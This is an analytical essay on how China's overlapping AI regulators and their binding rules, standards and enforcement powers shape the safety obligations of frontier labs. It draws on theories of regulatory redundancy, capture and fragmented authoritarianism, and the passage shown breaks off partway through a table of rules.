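# How Overlapping Chinese Regulators Shape the Safety Rules That AI Labs Follow

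## The agencies and the kinds of rules they make

China has no single regulator for artificial intelligence and no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content and data, writes most of the binding rules. The industry, science, commerce and police ministries, the economic planners, the market regulator and the intelligence service each regulate part of the field, and several of them sign one another's documents. The China AI Bulletin, a specialist newsletter, describes Chinese AI regulation as "fragmented across agencies". Fragmentation can produce overlaps, where two or more agencies may act on the same conduct, and gaps, where no agency has issued or enforced a binding duty for some risk.

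The form in which a frontier lab releases a model strongly affects who can stop the release, for what reasons, and which official demands the lab can ignore. ("Frontier lab" here means a leading Chinese developer of general-purpose models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax.) The lab must complete registration (*beian*) with the CAC to offer the model to the Chinese public as a chatbot. This registration is formally a filing but works as an approval in practice. The lab may also have to apply to the commerce ministry if it wants to transfer the underlying technology to a foreign buyer. Publishing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it on their own machines, has so far met little resistance. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) points out that observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025, yet labs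 have kept publishing weights. A lab that keeps the model for its own engineers needs no registration, because the 2023 rule on generative AI covers only services to the public.

### Who holds which power over a lab

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important of these agencies. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), a guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, describes it as the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI regulations. The CAC controls labs through the registration of their generative AI services. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed registration, according to its periodic notice of newly registered services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Other parts of the government go through the same process. The Ministry of Water Resources registered a model from its own information centre, China Daily reported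 in *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026).

The CAC gets credit for controlling content. Its core aim is content security, which means keeping politically sensitive or otherwise prohibited material out of what a service shows or generates. A Carnegie Endowment study of Chinese AI policy since 2017 describes specialised CAC teams that audit models with a strong focus on how often they respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions. A wrong answer about Tiananmen embarrasses the officials who approved the chatbot, while useful advice on making a nerve agent might go unnoticed for years. This is an inference about incentives, and it may be becoming less accurate. Sheehan writes that over roughly two years the CAC and the bodies under it have also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents (systems that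 carry out tasks on a user's behalf).

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has nearly the opposite job, which is to get technology into use. A typical success is the list of 34 leading smart factories that it and five other departments published on 9 November 2026, reported in the state news agency Xinhua's monthly survey of AI, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. It also licenses telecom and cloud providers, according to the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, so in principle it could take a service offline without using any AI rule.

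The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, funds large projects and, since ChatGPT appeared, has informally coordinated AI policy across the ministries. Its job is to promote growth, and Xinhua reports that on 3 November 2026 it promised to push for the use of AI in mining, work at height and disaster relief. The NDRC has no obvious power to halt a model launch. It would put pressure on a lab through its funding, computing capacity or shareholders, since the NDRC also houses the office that screens foreign investment for national security.

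The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led AI policy in 2017 but has since moved away from domestic rule-making. People there now call it "the OSTP of China", after the White House science office. It advises the leadership on where the science is heading and funds major research projects. MOST led the early push for AI ethics reviews, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) took the lead when they became a formal rule.

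MOST still has one strong regulatory tool, which it shares with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). This is the catalogue of technologies that firms may not export, or may export only with permission. According to MOFCOM's account, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, exporters may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and may freely export all others once they have registered the contract. On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) already requires a firm to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use, or comes under foreign ownership.

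MOFCOM's spokesperson explained the choices in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The prohibited group would include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the restricted group would include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the controls, and new open-source releases would get near-automatic licences. MOFCOM could therefore block a sale far more easily than an open-source download. A week after the announcement, AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that the two labs had won state approval for global use of their models.

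The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) polices competition, prices and consumer protection, and houses China's national standards authority. In 2021 it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. Its AI work so far is smaller in scale. Tech Jacks Solutions counts five published cases of AI-related unfair competition in February 2026. In November SAMR announced that China had worked with other countries on an international standard for generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models.

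The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, handles law enforcement in AI regulation and can open criminal investigations. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities, though outsiders know little about how it uses that role with particular labs. Both ministries measure success by public order and national security, and neither has a commercial reason to be lenient with developers.

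This kind of overlap is common in Chinese internet regulation. For example, the footer of the CAC's own website lists one registration number from MIIT and another from the police.

The agencies' behavior reflects competition for position as well as their mandates. The Carnegie Endowment study argues that an agency's influence depends partly on the order in which agencies sign a major regulation and on which of them coordinates its implementation, and that these rankings determine budgets and careers. If so, an agency gains from being listed early among a rule's signatories, whether or not the rule makes any model safer. Sheehan is more cautious, warning that turf wars inside the system are very hard to understand from outside.

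### Technical bodies, party commissions and local offices

Several organisations under the agencies cannot fine anyone but decide much of what compliance involves. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee overseen by the CAC, writes most AI safety standards and has a new working group that deals only with AI. A lab's engineers are likely to spend more time on TC260 test specifications than on the regulations above them. The CAC also oversees CNCERT, the national centre for responding to cyber incidents, which runs the CAC's website. CAICT, a research academy under MIIT, tests and certifies AI products and contributes to industry standards.

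Communist Party commissions sit above the agencies. According to Sheehan, almost all AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC, while the bodies above them give political direction and approval and seldom deal with regulatory detail. The CAC belongs to both levels, because it is a state regulator and also the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. An instruction from the CAC to a lab therefore comes from an organisation close to the top leadership. Documents may name the CAC either as the regulator or as the commission's office. The draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), which MIIT issued with ten other bodies, uses the second name.

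Other agencies have patrons too. Since 2023, MOST has served as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang of the Politburo Standing Committee. The NDRC has close ties to He Lifeng, who once headed it and now runs the office of the party's commission for economic affairs. When agencies disagree about a lab, they may therefore have to go well up the hierarchy to find someone who can settle the dispute.

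Chinese government units of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders, and a province has the same rank as a ministry. Authority runs along two lines, called *tiao* (branches) and *kuai* (lumps). A branch runs from a national agency down to its local counterparts. A lump is a territory whose local leadership coordinates every office in it. In the standard example, a city's environmental protection bureau answers to both the national environment agency and the mayor. If the agency wants a polluting plant closed and the mayor wants to keep its jobs, the bureau faces conflicting demands.

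AI registration follows the same structure, since a provider files with its local cyberspace office. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province. The cyberspace office there takes guidance from the CAC in Beijing and also works for provincial leaders, who can both protect and control a famous local company. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, Zhejiang authorities reportedly screen investors before they meet DeepSeek's managers and have told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees have also reportedly handed in their passports, though none of these constraints comes from an AI safety rule.

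### Which documents bind

Chinese agencies publish many documents about AI, and the titles don't reliably show how binding they are. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on research by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Ng arranges them in layers from binding regulations to voluntary standards. A more detailed ranking has seven levels.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example | What happens to a lab that ignores it |
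|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Cybersecurity Law | Fines, suspension of business, loss of licences; prosecution where the conduct is a crime |
| State Council regulation | China's cabinet | Regulations on technology imports and exports | Most of the same penalties, but no detention on the regulation's authority alone |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries | 2023 interim measures on generative AI | Penalties from any higher law that the rule invokes; otherwise warnings, public criticism and small fines |
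| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Labelling of AI-generated content | It may not lawfully sell or provide the product or service |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Basic security requirements for generative AI services | No direct penalty, but probable trouble wherever a regulator uses the standard as a test |
| Policy opinion | State Council or ministries | Opinions on "AI + Manufacturing" | No penalty; possible loss of funding, projects and goodwill |
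| Technical framework | Standards committees and research bodies | TC260's AI governance framework | Nothing for now |

Laws passed by the legislature have the most legal force but deal the least with AI. The legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in its 2025 revision, but the clause created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. No official draft of a general AI law exists. Scholars have written proposals for one, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* stresses that these have no legal effect. A lab's specific duties come mostly from departmental rules and the standards beneath them.

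The rank of departmental rules limits the penalties they can set. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, where no higher law or regulation covers the conduct, a departmental rule can set only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A 2021 State Council notice caps those fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in most cases, which is negligible for a company the size of ByteDance. A departmental rule has more force when it invokes a law with heavier penalties, or when the regulator can withhold something the lab needs, such as registration.

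When a matter falls within the powers of two or more ministries, the Legislation Law requires either a State Council regulation or a joint departmental rule from the ministries concerned. Joint issuance, in which several agencies sign one rule, gives each agency a say in the text and possibly a role in enforcing it. Because joint issuance is the ordinary legal result of divided authority, a long list of signatures does not necessarily mean that the leadership considers the subject especially important.

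Readers also can't tell how binding a document is from which agencies signed it. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes as promoting both standardised use and innovation. The CAC and the NDRC also signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan for using large models in industries from new materials to semiconductors. A lab that ignored the manufacturing plan would break no law, but it might well miss a subsidy.

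Recommended standards are the hardest to classify. They are formally voluntary, and a lab can depart from one and argue that it has met the underlying rule some other way, but the official reading its registration file may have only the standard to check against. Technical frameworks come earlier in the same process. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the second version of TC260's framework as a roadmap for standards, and Sheehan has since confirmed that the framework's list of risks is shaping batches of new standards. A lab can ignore a framework today without penalty, but it may face expensive retrofitting in two years.

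### Safety and security in one word

Chinese officials use a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so English translations vary. In one list of Chinese documents, the law firm HSF Kramer uses "cybersecurity" for a TC260 guide on labelling AI content and "safety" for TC260's governance framework. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, uses both "safety" and "security" for that framework in a single entry. The Concordia newsletter translates part of an official slogan as "safe/secure".

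The word *anquan* therefore covers at least four aims, and an official promise to strengthen it may concern any of them. Content security is the oldest of these aims in AI regulation. The Carnegie Endowment study finds that until about 2022 "AI safety" in China had largely meant control of content, and this aim still has the most developed regulatory system.

Consumer protection rules address harm to the person using the product. The clearest example is the CAC's 2026 rule on humanlike companion services. Providers must warn users who show signs of addiction, send everyone a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave without obstruction, according to a University of Cologne analysis. In the final text, regulators also added a ban on virtual partners for minors and softened several other requirements, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors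 and lays out AI agent threats*.

Data and cyber security rules address stolen information and vulnerable systems. For example, an organisation that stores facial data on more than 100,000 people must register with its local cyberspace office, according to a Chambers guide. The CAC, MIIT and the police all have responsibilities in this area.

Severe risks are large-scale harms, such as help with weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. They overlap with cyber security on hacking, where a lab's exposed servers are a cyber security problem but a model that can hack is a severe risk. Official interest in severe risks is growing, though binding duties have not kept pace. MOFCOM's spokesperson said one purpose of the new export list is to keep AI under human control, and in September 2026 the CAC flagged loss of control and biological risks, according to the newsletter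 AI Safety in China. The newsletter also found that China's first national standards on AI security, published in final form in 2025, covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

A lab can therefore comply fully with *anquan* requirements, and pass demanding tests, without anyone having checked whether its model helps to design a pathogen. Strict regulation of content is little evidence of strict regulation of severe risks. Official language also pairs security, in any of these senses, with other goals. Webster notes that the 2023 generative AI rule commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", a phrase that every agency can cite.

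### What would make an obligation stronger

To judge whether overlap strengthens or weakens an obligation, it helps to look at how much the obligation covers, how strict it is, how likely violations are to be detected, how they are penalised, and how labs actually behave. These don't always change together.

Coverage is the range of firms, conduct and risks that a duty applies to. A second agency adds coverage by regulating something the first does not. MOFCOM's proposed controls on malicious-code technology would do this, because that technology is fairly far from the CAC's traditional focus on content. Overlap would reduce coverage if each agency ignored a risk because it assumed another agency was handling it.

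Comparing drafts of a rule is the easiest way to see how strict its duties are. Each co-signing agency can add its own requirement or hold out for milder wording, and an agency charged with promoting industry has good reason to prefer milder wording. A rule with many signatories might therefore end up broad and mildly worded.

Detection means the likelihood that somebody notices a breach. Separate teams of inspectors should catch more breaches than one team would, provided they look at different things and talk to each other. But many Chinese duties depend on the company to act first. The companion rule, for example, requires a security assessment when a service launches, changes substantially, or passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If a provider doesn't report a major change, a second regulator helps only if it has its own way of finding out.

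Where agencies' powers overlap, their fines mostly cannot be added together. The Administrative Penalty Law forbids fining a company twice for the same act, and where several provisions apply, the one with the highest fine governs. Overlap can still increase a company's legal risk by adding penalties of a different type, as when the police open a criminal case over conduct for which the CAC could only issue a warning. It can also reduce that risk if agencies wait for one another to act.

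Company behaviour is the most important measure of a rule's effect and the hardest to attribute. In July 2026, days before the companion rule took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would switch off the features that let users build their own AI characters. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) links the shutdowns to the rule, while Doubao told its users only that it was adjusting the product. The timing makes the rule the likelier explanation, but it does not show whether the number of agencies behind the rule made any difference. The companies complied by withdrawing a product, which leaves the underlying models unchanged.

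## Theories of what happens when regulators overlap

Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether dividing authority among regulators helps or harms. They disagree partly because they use the word "overlap" for three arrangements that work differently. In duplicate inspection, several agencies inspect for the same risk. With divided risks, each agency guards against a different risk. In joint approval, several agencies must agree before a rule or decision takes effect.

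Chinese AI regulation contains all three. The CAC and the police can both look into a lab's data security. The CAC checks chatbots for prohibited content, while MOFCOM controls technology exports. Seven agencies signed the 2023 rule on generative AI.

### How each arrangement affects strictness, gaps and delay

When two agencies inspect a lab for the same thing, the lab's duty stays the same, and the second inspection mainly affects the chance that a violation is caught. It adds little delay as long as neither agency has to wait for the other, but it doesn't address risks that neither agency looks for.

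When each agency handles a different risk, each duty is about as strict as the agency responsible for it wants, and some cases fall outside every mandate. For example, neither CAC registration nor MOFCOM's export controls cover a dangerous model that a lab uses only internally. Adding a third agency helps only if its mandate covers that case.

Joint approval has opposite effects depending on what the agencies are approving. Suppose they are negotiating a new rule, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10 (very strict). The CAC wants an 8, while the industry ministry wants a 3 and dislikes excess strictness and excess laxity equally. The ministry will accept anything below 6, because a 6 is as far from its preference as no rule. The CAC can't get its 8 without help from higher authorities, and a stubborn negotiator at the ministry could push the result much closer to 3.

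If the agencies are approving the release of a model, any of them can block it, so the most cautious one decides. If each of three agencies would independently approve 80% of models, only about 51% would get past all three. Both kinds of joint approval take time, especially if the agencies review a file one after another.

| Arrangement | Strictness | Gaps | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate inspection | Same duty, with a different chance of detection | Remain wherever all the inspectors look at the same things | Small |
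| Divided risks | Varies with each agency's own priorities | Likely between mandates | Small, unless a product falls under several mandates |
| Joint approval of rules | Close to what the most reluctant agency will accept | Likely for contested risks, which negotiators can drop | Long |
| Joint approval of releases | Close to what the most cautious agency demands | Fewer, if each agency checks something different | Long |

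### Spare parts and relaxed inspectors

The classic argument for overlap comes from engineering. The political scientist Martin Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with a flight on an airliner with a faulty rudder, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that airliners are reliable because they are redundant, with more than one way of doing anything important.

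Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a post on a blog about American military procurement, traces the case for redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann. An engineer can make a system more reliable by perfecting one component or by adding several imperfect spares, which usually costs far less. Administrative reformers tend to remove spares instead. At the Pentagon, Robert McNamara used his budgeting system to find and eliminate duplicate weapons projects. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau objected that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts could not detect its own errors. His objection is strongest when officials don't yet know which risks will matter, as with AI, because a single agency would base the whole system on one guess.

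Spare parts improve reliability this much only if they fail independently. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran 2011) reviews a legal literature that makes the same assumption about government programmes. Food stamps and a tax credit for low earners both relieve poverty, so if one fails the other may still work. But Doran argues that American overlap is mostly an accident, produced by congressional committees protecting their jurisdictions. Nobody designed those programmes to fail independently, and there is little reason to think that anyone designed China's AI regulators that way either.

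Two inspectors can detect fewer violations than one if each relaxes because the other exists. If each independently detects 40% of violations, both miss a given violation with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so together they detect 64%. If each relaxes and detects only 20%, both miss with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and joint detection falls to 36%, below the 40% that one inspector would detect alone.

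Two inspectors who each have a detection rate of *e* do as well as a single diligent inspector when (1 − *e*)² = 0.6. Each inspector's detection rate would therefore have to fall by nearly half, from 40% to about 22.5%, before the pair did worse than the single inspector.

Independence means that a miss by one inspector doesn't change the chance that the other will miss too. If both have the same detection rate *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, the probability that at least one catches a violation is 2*p* − *p*² − *ρp*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 1 means that both always catch the same violations.

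| Each inspector detects | Joint detection if they never catch the same violation | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| 22.5% | 45% | 40% | 31% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 36% | 28% | 20% |

If the correlation is 0.5, the break-even rate rises from 22.5% to about 30%, so a smaller loss of effort makes two inspectors worse than one.

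Agencies' misses can easily become correlated by accident when they use the same test. Suppose half of all violations concern prohibited content and half concern severe risks. Two agencies use a test that catches 80% of the content violations and none of the severe-risk violations, so each agency detects 40% of all violations, as before. If their misses on content are independent, together they catch 96% of the content violations but only 48% of all violations. Even ten agencies using this test could not detect more than 50% of all violations. Chinese agencies that rely on the same TC260 specifications would have this problem however hard they worked.

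### Why inspectors might relax

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) formally models free-riding, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. In the model, several monitors independently guard a system. Effort is a burden to each of them, and all receive the same punishment if an error gets through. As the team grows, each monitor's effort matters less, so each tries less hard.

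Whether extra monitors make the system less safe depends on how quickly the cost of extra vigilance rises. If it rises quickly, relaxing slightly saves a monitor a lot, so nobody relaxes very far and extra monitors help. If it rises slowly, monitors relax a great deal and extra monitors do harm. The dividing line is an elasticity of one, at which a 1% change in a monitor's chance of missing an error changes the marginal cost of vigilance by 1%. At exactly that elasticity, two equally diligent inspectors in the example above would each settle at the break-even rate of 22.5%, so the second would not make the system safer.

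The same question arose in a dispute about guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could make the sites less secure. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the force's overall effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six.

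*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) compounded the 15% loss per guard instead of subtracting it, so each new guard leaves colleagues at 85% of their previous effectiveness. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% and never collapses. With a 5% loss per guard, it approaches 100%. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a generic security system and supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses about why extra guards can reduce security.

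Bunn's argument about the arithmetic is stronger, since nobody had measured how much guards relax. If each of the two inspectors above lost 15% of its effectiveness, each would still detect 34% of violations and the pair would detect about 56%. Bunn also pointed out that effort can rise with numbers. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A Chinese regulator facing a national champion such as ByteDance could similarly be braver alongside other regulators. Bunn's test was to stage mock attacks. AI regulators could be tested in a similar way, by planting known violations in test services and counting how many each agency finds.

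*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) adds the possibility that agencies' goals differ from those of the political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. Duplication can help when these goals conflict. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants, and free-riding can then make several agencies less effective than one. Duplication may also be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency that performs badly.

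This suggests that a second content regulator would add little in China, because the CAC already cares about content as much as the leadership does. Duplication is easier to justify for severe risks, if the leadership wants them controlled and the agencies would rather work on other things. But Chinese leaders can also move responsibilities between ministries, as they did when they restructured the science ministry in 2023, and the threat of losing responsibilities may partly substitute for a second regulator.

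Sharing information doesn't stop regulators from leaving investigations to one another, and can encourage it. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers who must each spend their own resources to audit the same agency. When one of them learns something, the others learn it too. Depending on the resources an audit takes, each overseer may wait for another to do it, and the group then audits less than its members would jointly like. Chinese AI regulators that pooled their findings would catch patterns that none could see alone, but each would have less reason to investigate.

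### Capture

Regulators can also treat a company leniently because it has won them over, which economists call capture. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing regulatory tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can protect against this. In a simplified example, a lab saves 10 million yuan by concealing a failed safety test. The lab can offer up to the full 10 million for silence if only one regulator knows, but if two know, it has to silence both with the same money, and either could earn credit by exposing the other.

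The full result in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* assumes that regulators offer secret deals the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics. It also concerns deals between a firm and an official who would otherwise do their job. Much of the leniency in Chinese AI policy requires no secret deal, because several agencies are officially charged with promoting the industry. Separating two regulators whose careers both depend on growth would not make either of them stricter.

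When regulators act can matter as well as how many there are. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares one monitor who checks a risky firm both before and after an accident with two monitors who split the job. Separation makes an investigation after the accident more likely and helps prevent regulatory capture. An agency that approved a chatbot has a reason not to investigate the chatbot's failures. In China, the CAC handles registration and much of the later enforcement, so the police or the market regulator would be the nearest equivalent of a separate monitor if they investigated.

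Protecting regulation from capture can make it less efficient. In Martimort (1999), *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, moving from one regulator to two reduces both the profit a firm can extract from its private information and the efficiency of the outcome.

The capture argument also reverses when agencies write rules together. A lab has to win over every inspector to escape duplicate inspection, but it may be able to weaken a jointly issued rule if just one ministry is willing to withhold its signature.

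### Contradictory demands and blame

Two agencies can give a company instructions that it can't follow at the same time, or disagree openly about what is legal. One such disagreement, which lasted two decades, weakened China's restriction on foreign investment in its internet companies. Almost all of these companies raised foreign capital through variable interest entities, offshore holding companies tied by contract to a Chinese business in which foreigners may not directly invest. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Zhang, 2024) recounts that various regulators expressed conflicting views on whether this was legitimate. A 2015 draft law from MOFCOM would have tightened control over these structures, but the final law of 2019 left them out, and investors took the omission as permission.

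More often, a company just pays more to comply. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied Chinese public-private partnerships, in which private contractors build or run public projects. They found that bureaucratic redundancy raised the contractors' compliance costs, though not linearly. Higher compliance costs don't necessarily improve safety. A lab's engineers might reformat one evaluation for three agencies instead of running a second evaluation.

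Shared responsibility also makes it harder to say who failed. In Cheng's model, monitors free-ride even though each one suffers the full punishment for an error. If each agency expects to pass some of the blame to another, it has even less reason to try. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024), an economic model of team incentives, finds that putting one person in charge can solve the problem, but only if everyone else is protected from punishment. That protection would be hard to promise in China, because the leadership would want to punish widely after a serious AI accident.

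Central officials can also shift blame to local ones. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) cites Sebastian Heilmann's research on how China often tries out policies locally before adopting them nationally. These experiments lower the risk for central officials and give them scapegoats if something goes wrong. Provincial cyberspace officials who know this have reason to keep their paperwork on every lab in order, even if that doesn't establish whether the lab's models are safe.

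### Fragmented authoritarianism

The arguments so far could apply to any government. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study focused on energy policy, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described a specifically Chinese version, known as fragmented authoritarianism. In their account, a ministry cannot order another of equal rank to cooperate, so it has to either bargain or persuade a common superior to intervene. Superiors have little time, so most disputes end in a compromise, often worded vaguely enough for everyone to sign.

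Bargaining continues after a policy is signed, because the officials who carry it out can interpret its vague parts to suit themselves. A strict proposal can therefore be weakened both before and after signing. Andrew Mertha's 2009 revision of the theory, based on disputes over dams, added activists, journalists and officials on the edges of the system, who could sometimes change a policy by finding allies within the system. AI labs are well placed to do the same because they have technical knowledge and famous founders.

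Zeng found this pattern in AI policy. Fourteen provinces had announced 20 AI plans by the end of 2016, before the State Council issued its 2017 AI plan, which foreign commentators saw as a command from Beijing that the provinces rushed to obey. Some provinces later relabelled existing plans as responses to the national one to collect central support. This is good evidence that local officials pursue their own interests under a national slogan. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, because the provinces were competing for something they wanted, and they don't compete to have the strictest chatbot inspections.

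Bartley (2025) argues in *China's AI Development Trajectory* that the theory has become less accurate under Xi Jinping. Local bargaining continues where growth and market incentives dominate, but when the party classes a technology as strategically vital, it takes direct control and makes ministries, companies and research institutes follow its priorities. Bartley dates this change in AI to around 2022, after local subsidies had failed to produce the intended results. China had aimed to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at about 30%. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local governments for reckless and duplicative investment in strategic industries.

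Bartley concludes that the system is a hybrid, with central control in some fields and bargaining in others. His evidence on chips, computing and local investment shows that Beijing can impose priorities when it wants to build something. It doesn't show that Beijing can also impose a safety duty that slows the same industry, and the leadership may prefer to let the ministries argue about that. Treating AI as a security matter could even weaken safety rules if the leadership worries most about falling behind the United States.

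### Cycles of laxity and harshness

Bargaining doesn't explain why Chinese regulators sometimes do almost nothing for years and then act forcefully. Zhang, a law professor, explains this with her "dynamic pyramid model" in her book *High Wire*. In Tech Policy Press' *How China Regulates Tech*, she names the model's three features as hierarchy, volatility and fragility. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR) says the model covers the structure, process and outcome of regulation.

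The cycle starts with officials who answer to their superiors more than to the public or the courts. While the leadership wants growth, agencies avoid actions that might hurt it, and news of harm travels slowly up the hierarchy. Once the leadership sees a crisis, it signals a change of direction, and every agency hurries to show loyalty, often going too far. Companies and investors retreat, the economy suffers, and the leadership signals agencies to relax. In an interview for The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang calls these cycles of easing and tightening characteristic of Chinese regulation.

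Her main example is the technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators released draft rules requiring online lenders to provide at least 30% of the money for loans made jointly with banks. The next day, the fintech company Ant Group had to suspend its share offering. About a week later, the market regulator, SAMR, published draft antitrust guidelines for internet platforms, and regulators of banking, data security and education soon joined in. The campaign cut the market value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. By September 2023, with the economy slowing, the CAC was proposing to relax its controls on sending data abroad.

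If this account is right, overlap has little effect for much of the cycle, because the agencies become lenient or harsh together depending on whether the leadership wants growth or discipline. In the detection example, a shared superior would make their inspections highly correlated. Overlap would matter most just after a signal from the leadership, when many agencies each impose a different penalty on the same company.

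Zhang places AI in the lenient phase and gives several reasons. The Chinese state regulates the industry but also invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products. American chip controls made strict regulation look like help for a rival. The economy was weak in 2023, and the government wanted to restore business confidence. Uncontrolled speech might threaten political stability, so officials were strict about content. They were relaxed about most other things because job losses, discrimination and invasions of privacy had not yet threatened that stability. The 2023 rule on generative AI also signaled to investors, courts and other agencies that Beijing wanted the industry to grow.

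Zhang expects this leniency to be dangerous mainly because the harm might be irreversible by the time the leadership could see it, even though the government would probably respond forcefully to a clear AI threat. She was writing in 2024, and later events fit her account only partly. The CAC has turned towards psychological harm and AI agents through ordinary rule-making, without a general crackdown on AI companies. That could be the start of a gradual tightening that her model doesn't predict, or a modest adjustment within a lenient phase.

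### Predictions

These theories disagree about enough to make them testable. Five predictions can be checked against Chinese evidence.

1. When a draft written by one agency gains co-signers, its duties on labs should become milder, particularly if the new signatories promote industry. The softening should be smaller where the leadership has declared a matter vital to security. Final texts that are regularly as strict as their drafts would count against the bargaining theory.

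2. Binding duties should cluster around what each agency gets credit for, leaving severe risks with guidance at most. A mandatory test for help with weapons or for loss of control, from any agency, would show that divided mandates can close this gap.

3. A second agency should uncover additional violations only if it has its own tests or sources of information. If agencies rely on the same standards and the same registration file, nearly all cases should come from one of them.

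4. Penalties should arrive in bursts across several agencies after a signal from the leadership, with quiet periods in between. Steady enforcement by agencies acting at different times would count against Zhang's model.

5. Merging overlapping regulators, or putting one clearly in charge, should improve enforcement if free-riding and blame-shifting were the main problems. If redundancy and protection from capture were doing useful work, the same reform should let more violations through.

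## Binding rules and the agencies that signed them

One of these predictions is that binding duties cluster around what each agency gets credit for, leaving severe risks with guidance at most. The wording of China's AI rules is a direct test of this. Seven texts matter most to a frontier lab. The CAC led five of them, MIIT led the one on ethics review, and the national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The seven texts impose dozens of duties concerning content, labels, minors and personal data, but none specifically requires a lab to find out whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

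| Text and start date | Signatories, in order | Who must comply | Enforcers | Penalties in the text itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | CAC, MIIT, police, SAMR | Online services that use algorithms to select, rank or generate information | The signatories, with the CAC coordinating | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some breaches |
| Deep synthesis, January 2023 | CAC, MIIT, police | Services that generate or alter media, and their technical suppliers | The signatories, with the CAC coordinating | None; refers to other laws |
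| Generative AI, August 2023 | CAC, NDRC, education ministry, MOST, MIIT, police, broadcasting regulator | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China | The signatories and the press authorities, with no coordinator | Warnings and suspension, but no fines |
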